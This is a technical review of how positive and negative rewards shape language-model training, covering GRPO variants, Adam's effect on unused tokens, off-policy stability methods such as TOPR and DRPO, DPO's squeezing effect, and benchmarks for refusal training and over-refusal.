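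In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, in which the model has little ability at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on synthetic logic puzzles that both models almost always got wrong. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train on correct and incorrect answers together, and left out one or the other in the remaining runs.

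| Training | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: logic puzzles | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Both signs | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Positive-only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Negative-only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

Training only on correct answers (positive-only) and only on incorrect answers (negative-only) gave similar results in mathematics. On the puzzles, negative-only training did not improve the models, while positive-only training produced more than half of the gain from training on both kinds of answers. When one of eight attempts succeeds, positive-only training reinforces only the correct answer. Negative-only training discards that answer and penalizes the other seven, which mostly makes different wrong answers more likely.

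Negative-only training kept entropy high on the puzzles but didn't improve accuracy, since varied answers are of little use when almost none of them are right.

The Llama results are a useful replication outside the Qwen family, but they don't perfectly fit the paper's summary. Wu and colleagues class mathematics as unfamiliar to Llama and conclude that negative-only training brings no noticeable improvement on unfamiliar tasks. Yet negative-only training raised Llama's mathematics score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for training on both correct and incorrect answers. Llama could already solve about a third of the MATH500 problems, which may be enough for penalties to work.

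### Gains from meaningless rewards

Many of these experiments use Qwen models on mathematics, where these models improve under almost any training. Wu and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with random ones, and then with incorrect ones. They also tried entropy minimization, which makes the model more confident in its answers without checking whether they are correct.

| Training signal | Qwen: MATH500 | Llama: MATH500 | Qwen: logic puzzles |
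|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 | 10.2 |
| Incorrect rewards | 57.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| Entropy minimization | 70.8 | 38.3 | 1.5 |

Qwen improved more than half as much with random rewards as with correct rewards, and nearly as much with entropy minimization as with correct rewards. A large rise in Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from its correct or incorrect answers. Llama lost about six points with random or incorrect rewards.

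One suspected cause is that test problems leaked into Qwen's original training data. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. They argue that general familiarity matters more than leaks, because random rewards also helped both models on arithmetic-like "Operation" puzzles that neither could complete from memory. Qwen's score rose from 27.2 to 53.6, and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2.

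This problem affects pass@1 more than the comparison at high k. Entropy minimization can reproduce the gain in accuracy, but it narrows the model's output, so it can't easily explain how negative-only training raised pass@1 while preserving pass@256. The logic puzzles are a better test of what penalties can teach, and negative-only training failed on them.

### How much weight to give mistakes

Developers can also train a model on both its correct and incorrect answers. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE does this, giving correct answers a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones. It tied with PPO for the best pass@1 on MATH and almost fully preserved pass@256. It also avoided the deterioration that occurred during long training on incorrect answers alone.

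Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either correct or incorrect answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute size, as expected with Adam, which largely cancels changes in overall scale. Giving correct answers half the weight of incorrect ones worked best on validation problems, although they tested this only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 are closer than they appear because the two teams applied them to different quantities. GRPO-style advantages add up to zero before weighting, so a ratio of 0.5 makes the total push from successes half that from failures. Zhu and colleagues applied their ratio of 0.1 to raw rewards, which don't generally add up to zero. If three quarters of answers are right, the total push per hundred answers is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 from successes and 25 from failures, which is a ratio of 0.3.

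The order of training may matter too. Mu and colleagues trained their smaller model in three stages. It averaged 49.6 over ten tests when the first two stages used only incorrect answers and the last used both correct and incorrect answers. It averaged 47.5 when all three stages used both, and 49.0 when all three used only incorrect answers.

Tang and colleagues also proposed a finer adjustment called A3PO. It starts by doubling the advantages of the least likely fifth of tokens in correct answers and the most likely fifth in incorrect answers. Because of how the softmax works, both changes tend to raise entropy. The extra weight then shrinks to zero over 200 steps, because heavier penalties widened the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.

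A3PO strengthens both the rewards for unusual successes and the penalties on confident mistakes. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher than DAPO's, depending on the model. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 48.3 with neither adjustment, 50.8 with either one alone and 53.2 with both, so the two adjustments helped equally.

### Separating sign from difficulty

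Changing the balance between rewards and penalties often also changes which problems the model learns from. Suppose a developer emphasizes failures by setting the baseline 0.1 above each problem's solve rate. On a problem with a 50% solve rate, right answers have an advantage of +0.4 and wrong answers −0.6. On a problem with a 95% solve rate, right answers have an advantage of −0.05, so training penalizes even right answers. If the model improves, the cause could be the extra penalties or the change in which problems it learns from.

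Decugis and colleagues, a team at Meta, designed AsymGRPO to hold the balance constant across problems. It starts from the advantages of Dr. GRPO, the variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and divides the negative ones by a number δ:

$$A_i=\begin{cases} r_i-\bar r & \text{if the answer is right}\\[1ex] (r_i-\bar r)/\delta & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are right, the two successes contribute +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each, so the total is zero when δ = 1. With δ = 0.5, each failure contributes −0.5 and the total is −1.5. Successes then have half the total weight of failures, whatever the difficulty of the problem.

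This separates the two factors better than moving the baseline, but a heavier penalty on failures still shifts some emphasis toward easy problems. Updates from successes and failures point in the same direction on average, so the average update on a problem with solve rate p is (1 − p + p/δ) times the slope of its solve rate. With δ = 0.5, this factor is 1.1 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 1.9 for one it solves 90% of the time.

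The team tested programming models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and a software-engineering agent with 35 billion, but reported AsymGRPO results only for the two smaller sizes. At 7 billion parameters, a δ above 1, which favors successes, made entropy collapse, and a δ below 1 raised it. Decugis and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of correct answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as strongly correlated as those of failed ones. Rewarding successes therefore repeatedly pushes the network in similar directions, while penalizing failures pushes it in more varied ones.

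### Why Adam lifts tokens the model never writes

Decugis and colleagues trace the change in entropy to the Adam optimizer. The average update can't explain the change, because on any one problem δ affects the update's size but not its direction.

Qwen 2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, most of which never appear in answers to programming problems. For each token j, the last layer of the network stores a list of parameters w_j. It multiplies this list by h, the network's internal representation of the text so far, to get the token's logit. Every success pushes the logits of unsampled tokens down slightly, and every failure pushes them up. For a token that doesn't appear in the batch, the combined push on its parameters is approximately

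$$-\,m\,\pi_j\,\bar h$$

where m is the sum of the advantages over all sampled tokens, π_j is the token's probability and h̄ is the average representation. If the advantages add up to zero, the pushes cancel. If failures dominate, m is negative and the token's logit rises.

In plain gradient descent this hardly matters, because the push is proportional to a tiny probability. A token with a probability of one in a billion gets a millionth of the push of a token with a probability of one in a thousand. Adam, however, divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradients. A parameter whose gradients are always tiny therefore takes steps about as large as any other, provided that they keep pointing the same way. The probability cancels out, leaving

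$$\Delta w_j\approx-\eta\;\mathrm{sign}(m)\;\mathrm{sign}(\bar h)$$

where η is the step size. Every unsampled token gets the same change, whether it is a plausible alternative or a fragment of Thai text in a Python program. The changes are small but accumulate over thousands of steps. Raising a logit by 5 multiplies the token's probability by about 148 relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

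The proof is exact only for a simplified version of Adam that uses just the sign of each gradient. The effect also appeared in simulations with a standard Adam setting, for tokens the model sampled much less often than once every 1,000 steps. The trained networks fit the theory well. In runs with unbalanced signs, more than 99.9% of the vocabulary moved the same way along the main direction of change in the last layer.

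This effect probably contributed to the garbled text in Tang and colleagues' experiment, which used AdamW, a close relative of Adam. They attribute the garbling to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens. But with the softmax alone, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that are already fairly likely, whereas Adam can make completely irrelevant tokens more likely.

It may also explain why Zhu and colleagues saw a late decline with negative-only training but not with their weighted version. The sum of the advantages is always negative in negative-only training. In the weighted version, where correct answers have a weight of 0.1 and incorrect answers a weight of 1, the sum becomes positive and the lift reverses once the model gets more than 91% of its training answers right. Neither team tested this explanation.

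### Entropy is not diversity

Zhu and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that a model can still find different solutions, but Decugis and colleagues found that across their training methods, higher entropy tended to go with lower pass@100, their measure of diversity. Lower entropy didn't mean faster learning either. Entropy rises whether probability spreads to useful alternatives or to irrelevant tokens.

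The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The "harder problems" method keeps positive and negative advantages balanced and multiplies each one by the group's failure rate.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 15.2 | 52.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 |
| AsymGRPO, δ = 0.5 | 35.7 | 60.5 |
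| Harder problems | 40.3 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 |

Doubling the penalties lowered both scores slightly compared with Dr. GRPO, while shifting weight toward harder problems raised both. In this experiment, how the problems were weighted affected diversity more than the balance between rewards and penalties did. The best pass@100 scores came from methods that put the most weight on problems with solve rates between 25% and 40%.

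On AIME 2024, AsymGRPO raised pass@1 from 37.9 to 43.1 and lowered pass@100 from 81.4 to 79.2. These differences are within the margin of error, but they are in the opposite direction from Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties preserve variety while somewhat reducing accuracy. Training length could explain the discrepancy. Decugis and colleagues typically trained for about 20,000 steps, long enough for the increase in unused tokens' probability to build up, while Zhu and colleagues observed a decline after hundreds of steps. The sampling temperature also differed. Decugis and colleagues used 1, while Zhu and colleagues used 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens even less likely to be sampled.

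### Why the best balance may depend on size

Decugis and colleagues used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model. They argue that a small model's correct answers tend to rely on a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them soon leads to collapse, while extra penalties keep the model exploring. When a larger model's correct answers are as varied as its incorrect ones, neither needs extra weight.

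The side effects were also milder in the larger model. About 97% of the total change to the small model, trained with a δ of 0.3, was in its last layer, compared with 4% for the large model, trained with a δ of 0.8. But the large model also had a gentler setting, came from a different family, and trained on longer answers and harder problems. Decugis and colleagues also report no accuracy figures for AsymGRPO at the larger size, so there is very little evidence for the plausible idea that larger models need less emphasis on failures.

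Their final method, FADE, adjusts the balance during training:

$$\delta=1+H-H^*,\quad\text{limited to the range from 0.3 to 1}$$

H is the current entropy and H* is a target, typically about half the initial entropy. While entropy is above the target, successes and failures have equal weight. For example, if the target is 1 and entropy falls to 0.6, δ becomes 0.6 and the penalties become 1.67 times as large. FADE also shifts its focus from harder to easier problems as the model's average solve rate rises. Entropy collapsed without the adjustment to δ, and the model lost diversity when the focus stayed fixed.

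At 32 billion parameters, FADE led Dr. GRPO on LiveCodeBench by only 1.1 points at pass@1 and 1.6 at pass@100. The small model did best on that benchmark with an entropy target of 1.0. By 40,000 steps, 67% of the total change in that run was in the last layer, compared with 6% in a run with a target of 0.5. A model can therefore perform well with a large shift in its last layer, and the harm from penalties probably depends on when they apply and how long they last.

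## Training on stored answers: where penalties become unstable

Developers often train a model on stored answers, from an older version of the model or from another model, because producing and scoring new ones takes a lot of time and computation. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) note in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive, for example when it depends on running code or on human feedback.

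Rewards work well with stored answers because a good answer is worth imitating whoever wrote it. Penalties work badly because training keeps penalizing a stored mistake no matter how unlikely the model has become to repeat it. Arnal and colleagues add that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, since it may rarely produce them anyway.

### An objective with no upper limit

Suppose right answers get +1 and wrong answers −1, and training applies the plain REINFORCE update to stored answers. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write out what this maximizes:

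$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\in\text{right}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\in\text{wrong}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Here μ(y) is the probability of answer y under the model that generated the data, and π(y) is its current probability under the model being trained.

The model maximizes the first sum by producing the stored right answers in the same proportions as the data, which is ordinary imitation. The second sum has no maximum. As the logit of a stored wrong answer falls toward minus infinity, its log-probability does too, and the minus sign turns this into an unlimited gain.

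The objective can therefore increase even when the model gets much worse. Suppose half the stored answers are right and half are wrong. Halving the probability of every right answer lowers the objective by 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35. Making every wrong answer a thousand times less likely raises it by 0.5 × 6.9 = 3.45, even if those answers were already too rare to matter in practice. In on-policy training, the two changes together would lower the objective, because such rare answers barely affect the average reward.

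Le Roux and colleagues tested this objective on Llama 3 8B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each problem, about a third of which were wrong. All training used these stored answers. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point. By the end, most of its answers lacked the phrase that was supposed to introduce the final result, so they didn't count as answers.

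Stopping early or adding a KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point avoids the collapse. Le Roux and colleagues argue that both work by reducing the influence of the wrong answers, which limits how much the model can learn before it needs new data. In their test, the model also made little progress with PPO's limit on each update, because most of the stored answers soon passed the limit and stopped contributing.

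### Fading out the penalty

Their own method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), treats right and wrong answers differently. Right answers keep their full weight. Each wrong answer gets the weight

$$w(y)=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)$$

If the old model gave a wrong answer a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 1%, the penalty has a tenth of its original strength. Penalties therefore weaken as wrong answers become less likely, as they do with on-policy sampling, and the objective has an upper limit. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any fixed minimum weight on the penalties, however small, would remove that limit.

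TOPR keeps the full weight on right answers so that the model can recover a good answer that has become unlikely. If the ratio used for wrong answers also applied to right ones, a right answer with a probability near zero would get almost no reward. Versions with and without the full weight performed about equally well when right answers were plentiful, but only TOPR still worked when they were scarce. The version without the full weight reached a slightly higher peak accuracy.

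On GSM8K, TOPR did better than PPO, DPO and positive-only training. Positive-only training was stable but clearly less accurate. The penalties mainly helped with problems that the model had rarely or never solved, and they also taught it to follow the required format. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with TOPR to check solutions to harder problems raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9% and cut the share of its verdicts that software couldn't read from 34.2% to 0.9%.

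TOPR weakens penalties, and with long answers it may do so too early. The ratio covers the whole answer, so small changes in the probability of each token multiply. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% less likely, the ratio falls to 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02, and the penalty almost disappears although the model's behavior has hardly changed. The method also requires the probability that the original model gave each answer, which developers don't have for text written by people.

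### Lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues took the simpler approach of keeping the penalties and lowering the baseline, which raises every advantage. This would leave the average update unchanged in on-policy training, but it changes where training ends up when the answers are stored.

Let V be the baseline and b the average reward of the stored answers minus V. For a model with a separate logit for every answer, the average update is

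$$\Delta z_y=\alpha\,\big[\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-b\,\pi(y)\big]$$

The first term is a constant push that depends only on the stored data. If b is positive, the second term holds back an answer's logit more strongly as the answer becomes more likely, so training settles down. If the baseline equals the average reward, b is zero and the second term vanishes. Every logit then moves at a constant speed indefinitely, and the answer with the largest first term eventually takes all the probability.

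Suppose the old model gave one correct solution 30% of the time, a different correct solution 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is 0. The table shows where training ends for three baselines.

| Baseline | First correct solution | Second correct solution | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (positive-only) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 0 (the average reward) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

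A higher baseline means heavier penalties, and when training on stored answers, it narrows the model's behavior. In the on-policy bandit experiments, a higher baseline broadened behavior, because the agent kept getting penalized for whichever arm it favored. A stored dataset doesn't change with the model's behavior, so nothing corrects the drift toward a single answer.

Arnal and colleagues confirmed this in a bandit with 100 arms, where the stored choices had an average reward of about 0.54. The policy kept many arms when the baseline was below that average, but collapsed onto one arm when the baseline was at or above it. They then repeated the procedure 40 times, using each final policy to generate the data for the next round. Baselines below the average improved the policy in every round, and those of 0.5 or less led to better final policies than 0.525 or 0.54. With baselines at or above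 the average, the policy never recovered from its first collapse.

The same threshold appeared in training Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, with eight answers per question and rewards of +1 and −1. The model that generated the answers was updated only every 250 steps. The baseline was the average reward of each group of eight, plus a constant shift. All seven runs with no shift collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 were more stable. In a wider comparison, training accuracy improved as the shift rose from −0.5 toward zero, and shifts above zero led to collapse sooner. GRPO also uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so it is at this threshold when its data are old, although its limit on each update gives it some protection.

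Lowering the baseline slows learning, and the model learns less from its mistakes. A lowered baseline can even reinforce mistakes. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, the average reward is −1, the shifted baseline is −1.1, and each answer gets an advantage of +0.1.

These results seem to conflict with those of Le Roux and colleagues, who got the best accuracy when right answers made up only 10% to 20% of the data after weighting. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this corresponds to *raising* the baseline to between 0.6 and 0.8. Their method, TOPR, can start with heavy penalties because it shrinks each penalty as the wrong answer becomes unlikely. Arnal and colleagues' method doesn't do this, so they had to use lighter penalties from the start.

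### The lowered baseline as imitation

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every advantage, and the update then splits into two parts:

$$(r-b+\delta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)+\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

where b is now the original baseline. The second part raises the probability of every stored answer by the same rule, whether the answer is right or wrong. This is the update for imitating the whole dataset, with strength δ. It explains why the lowered baseline rewards wrong answers when a whole group fails.

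Le Roux and colleagues had already shown that a negative baseline pulls the model toward the policy that generated the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also describes the extra term as imitation of an older version of the model. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) used the same split in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* to prove what effect this imitation has.

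The shift makes the model pessimistic about answers that the data don't cover. A model that has seen few answers of some kind may overestimate how good they are, and the shift counteracts this by pulling the model toward the data. With the shift, the paper's guarantee requires data that cover only the good policy the result is compared with, rather than every policy the model could learn. For a similar reason, positive reward shifts helped the simulated robots that learned from recorded steps.

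The proof applies to a version of the method with a KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues left out of their experiments. It also uses a shift that halves when the number of prompts quadruples, so a shift of −0.1 is unlikely to be the best choice for every dataset.

### Learning from failures alone

If imitating the starting model can balance the penalties, a model should be able to learn from stored failures alone. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2025). Their method can use answers people liked, answers they disliked, or both, and doesn't need them in pairs. They applied it to language models and simulated control tasks.

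Learning from negative feedback alone was stable as long as a strong enough KL term kept the model close to a reference model. This term becomes very large if the model stops producing outputs that the reference model often produces, so it can outweigh a penalty that would otherwise grow without limit. Positive feedback doesn't need this protection, because there is a limit to how closely a model can imitate an answer.

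A simple calculation shows how strong the KL term must be. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the training data consist only of its failures. A failure that makes up 1% of the reference model's answers then makes up 2% of the training data. The penalty pushes its probability down with a weight of 2%, and a KL term of strength λ pulls it up with a weight of λ × 1%. If λ is below 2, the failure's log-probability falls without limit. If λ is 3, training settles at a point where the model is right 75% of the time, and if λ is 2.5, it settles at 83%. The best setting is therefore just above the point where training becomes unstable, as it was with the lowered baseline.

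The model improves here without being shown a right answer because the KL term keeps it close to the reference model's behavior while the penalties remove the failures. This works only if the reference model already produces right answers fairly often.

### Weakening penalties on remote outputs

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, asked which penalties cause the damage. They call an output remote if the current model gives it a very low probability. In a language model, the penalty on a stored output doesn't fade as the output becomes more remote. For a robot that chooses a number, such as a steering angle, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the stored action and the robot's current choice.

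Their analysis also shows why penalties are worth keeping. Suppose the successful steering angles average 2 degrees and the failures average 1 degree. Positive-only training settles at 2. If ρ is the total weight of the failures divided by that of the successes, training on both settles at

$$2+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(2-1)$$

The angle settles at 3 degrees when ρ is 0.5 and at 11 degrees when ρ is 0.9. When ρ reaches 1, it never settles and keeps drifting away. Penalties can therefore move a policy beyond the best examples in its data, which imitation can't do, but we can't tell from the formula whether 3 degrees is better than 2.

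Huo and colleagues built a simulated task in which the best action lay beyond the successful ones. Moderate penalties worked better than training on successes alone, but with stronger penalties the model overshot and its performance then collapsed. In a related test, removing the penalties on remote actions prevented the collapse, while removing those on nearby actions did not. Weakening all the penalties also prevented it, so the collapse probably depended on how hard the penalties pushed the model.

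One remedy, DRPO, leaves a penalty unchanged until the output's probability π falls below a threshold π₀. Below that, it multiplies the penalty by (π/π₀)ᵏ, where k controls how quickly the penalty fades. If the threshold is 1% and k is 2, an output with a probability of 0.1% gets a hundredth of the original penalty. TOPR is the special case where k is 1 and the threshold is the probability that the old model gave the output. Under repeated penalties, a stored output's probability still falls, but much more slowly than the exponential decline that occurs without fading.

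The DRPO experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. The model was Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on a fixed set of stored answers. In the table, "most likely answer" means the model always picked its most probable next token.

| Method | Most likely answer correct | At least one of 8 correct | Valid expression |
|---|---|---|---|
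| Lowered baseline | 6.8% | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| TOPR (a variant) | 7.5% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| DRPO | 7.6% | 15.7% | 99.4% |
| DPO | 2.3% | 8.5% | 66.2% |

DRPO's lead over the other two stable methods is small. In a separate comparison with two runs per setting, positive-only training reached 14.0% with eight attempts and DRPO reached 15.7%, so even well-controlled penalties added less than two points. DRPO also requires tuning a threshold and a fading rate, and it has no way to detect whether a penalty on a remote output is still useful. For Countdown, it measured remoteness as an average over an answer's tokens, which avoids TOPR's problem with long answers.

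### When chosen and rejected answers both become less likely

DPO performed worst on Countdown although it pairs every penalty with a reward. Its loss for one pair, with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The bracket compares how much the log-probability of each answer has changed since training began.

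The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes. It starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.20 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 10, a gap of 15. It also drops to 0.20 if the chosen answer's log-probability *falls* by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 25, because the gap is still 15. The loss therefore does not favor the first outcome, in which the chosen answer became more likely.

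The second outcome can easily happen because both answers share the network's parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the directions in which the parameters must move to make each answer more likely. DPO moves them along g⁺ − g⁻, so for a small step the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } \|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2$$

The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two directions overlap. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 1, ‖g⁻‖² is 4 and the overlap is 1.5. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by −0.5 and the rejected answer's by −2.5, so the gap widens by 2 while both answers become less likely. This happens when the two answers are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient, which is common when the rejected answer contains less likely tokens.

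DPO's updates weaken over time, but their strength depends on the gap, not on how unlikely the rejected answer has become. At a gap of 15 with β = 0.1, the updates to both answers still have 36% of their original strength.

### The squeezing effect in trained models

Repeated penalties on unlikely answers can cause the squeezing effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland identified. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured it in Pythia-410M, a small open language model, using human preferences between chatbot answers. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35. The gap between them widened by 14.45, so training succeeded as measured by the loss.

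A drop of 11.90 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it would make each token about 11% less likely. The log-probability of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85, while that of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, so the lost probability didn't go to other reasonable answers.

The table compares DPO with three alternatives on the same model. IPO trains toward a fixed-size gap, and Cal-DPO also steers the changes toward a fixed target. Gate-DPO, by Mouiche and Bahi, weakens the penalty on a rejected answer when its tokens have become unlikely on average.

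| Method | Change in gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

All three alternatives produce a smaller gap and largely avoid the squeeze. IPO and Cal-DPO do so without accounting for how unlikely the rejected answer is, which suggests that much of the damage comes from widening a gap that is already wide enough. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, a longer round of imitation before preference training, didn't help here, and the chosen answers still fell by 12.20.

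The size of the effect varies greatly between models. With the same preference data, chosen answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size. They rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B with a different dataset. Mouiche and Bahi don't explain the difference.

It is also less certain how much the squeeze harms the answers users see. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred answers from models trained with the gate to answers from models trained without it 52% to 69% of the time, but on only 30 prompts. The Countdown results are stronger evidence of harm, since a third of the DPO model's answers weren't valid expressions. In safety training, the displaced probability has even gone to harmful answers, so models trained to prefer refusals refused less often.

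### Plausible and obvious mistakes

Developers can also choose which mistakes to penalize. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) compared obvious mistakes with plausible ones, which are well-organized solutions that look correct but end in a wrong answer. To get plausible ones, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a model to produce wrong answers. They gave it extra reward if a second model, trained to recognize good solutions, rated the reasoning highly.

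They then took three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and trained them further with DPO. The chosen answers were always the model's own correct ones. The rejected answers came from ordinary sampling, from a generator trained with a language model as the judge of quality, or from the plausible-mistake generator. The table gives the average of seven test scores. (The averages in the paper are an eighth lower because they divide the seven scores by eight.)

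| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| + DPO, ordinary mistakes | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| + DPO, judge-trained generator | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| + DPO, plausible mistakes | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible mistakes improved all three models. The gains were small, at 0.3 to 0.6 points, well below the 2.03% that the paper's abstract reports. They were also uneven: the larger Qwen model gained nearly five points on a science quiz but lost more than three on a harder one. The harm from ordinary mistakes is clearer, especially for the smallest model, which lost more than four points.

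Di and colleagues argue that the model learns little from rejecting obvious mistakes because they are too easy to tell apart from correct solutions. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation. Penalties do the most unintended damage when applied to answers the model was already unlikely to give. An obvious mistake is probably such an answer, while a plausible one is more likely to resemble something the model would write. Di and colleagues didn't measure how probable the rejected answers were, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

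## Refusal training: demonstrations compared with penalties

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. The trained model may still help with some harmful requests, and it may also refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests alone, so evaluations need to include harmless requests too.

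The model can basically either help or refuse, so a penalty for the wrong choice should carry almost as much information as a demonstration of the right one. But a refusal can be worded in countless ways, and penalizing a preachy refusal doesn't show the model how to write a brief, polite one.

### Penalties on top of demonstrations

In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on demonstrations in which the response analyzed the request step by step before helping or refusing. GPT-4o wrote these responses, guided by a set of safety rules. The researchers then trained the model further with either DPO or PPO. They tested each version on 210 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that looked suspicious, using GPT-4 to judge the responses.

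| Llama 3 8B | Safety on harmful requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Plain demonstrations | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Reasoning, then DPO | 0.952 | 0.866 |
| Reasoning, then PPO | 0.924 | 0.910 |

DPO reduced the number of unsafe answers from 20 to 10 but raised the number of over-refusals from 20 to 28. PPO lowered unsafe answers to 16 and over-refusals to 19, changes small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had balanced DPO's 738 preference pairs between harmful and harmless requests, so lopsided data can't easily explain its extra refusals.

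Neither DPO nor PPO is a pure penalty, since both also reinforce good responses. DPO used stored pairs, while PPO used fresh responses and a reward model trained on 4,182 pairs. The paper defines PPO's reward as always positive, but a reward below the baseline still acts as a penalty.

The content of the demonstrations mattered more than what was added afterward. Plain demonstrations, which came with the dataset and lacked the step-by-step analysis, hardly helped Llama. Mistral 7B also did better with reasoning, scoring 0.828 for safety and 0.938 for avoiding over-refusal, compared with 0.771 and 0.733 for plain demonstrations. For Qwen 7B, however, reasoning reduced over-refusals but lowered the safety score from 0.690 to 0.609. The two sets of demonstrations had different authors, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

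### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating demonstrations from rewards. A language model checks whether simple statements about each response are true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A weighted sum of the results forms the rule-based reward. PPO then maximizes the sum of this reward and the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings.

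The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked responses in the right order. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks highest, followed by a preachy refusal and then a harmful answer. For a harmless request, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal. The method therefore discourages both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

They also trained the model on demonstrations of ideal responses before PPO, and tested what happened when they left out either the demonstrations or the rule-based reward. The table shows the results for a medium-sized model. (The paper's appendix appears to have swapped the headings of the two main columns, so the table follows the paper's text and its other results.)

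| Safety training | Safe responses | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Demonstrations only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based reward only | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

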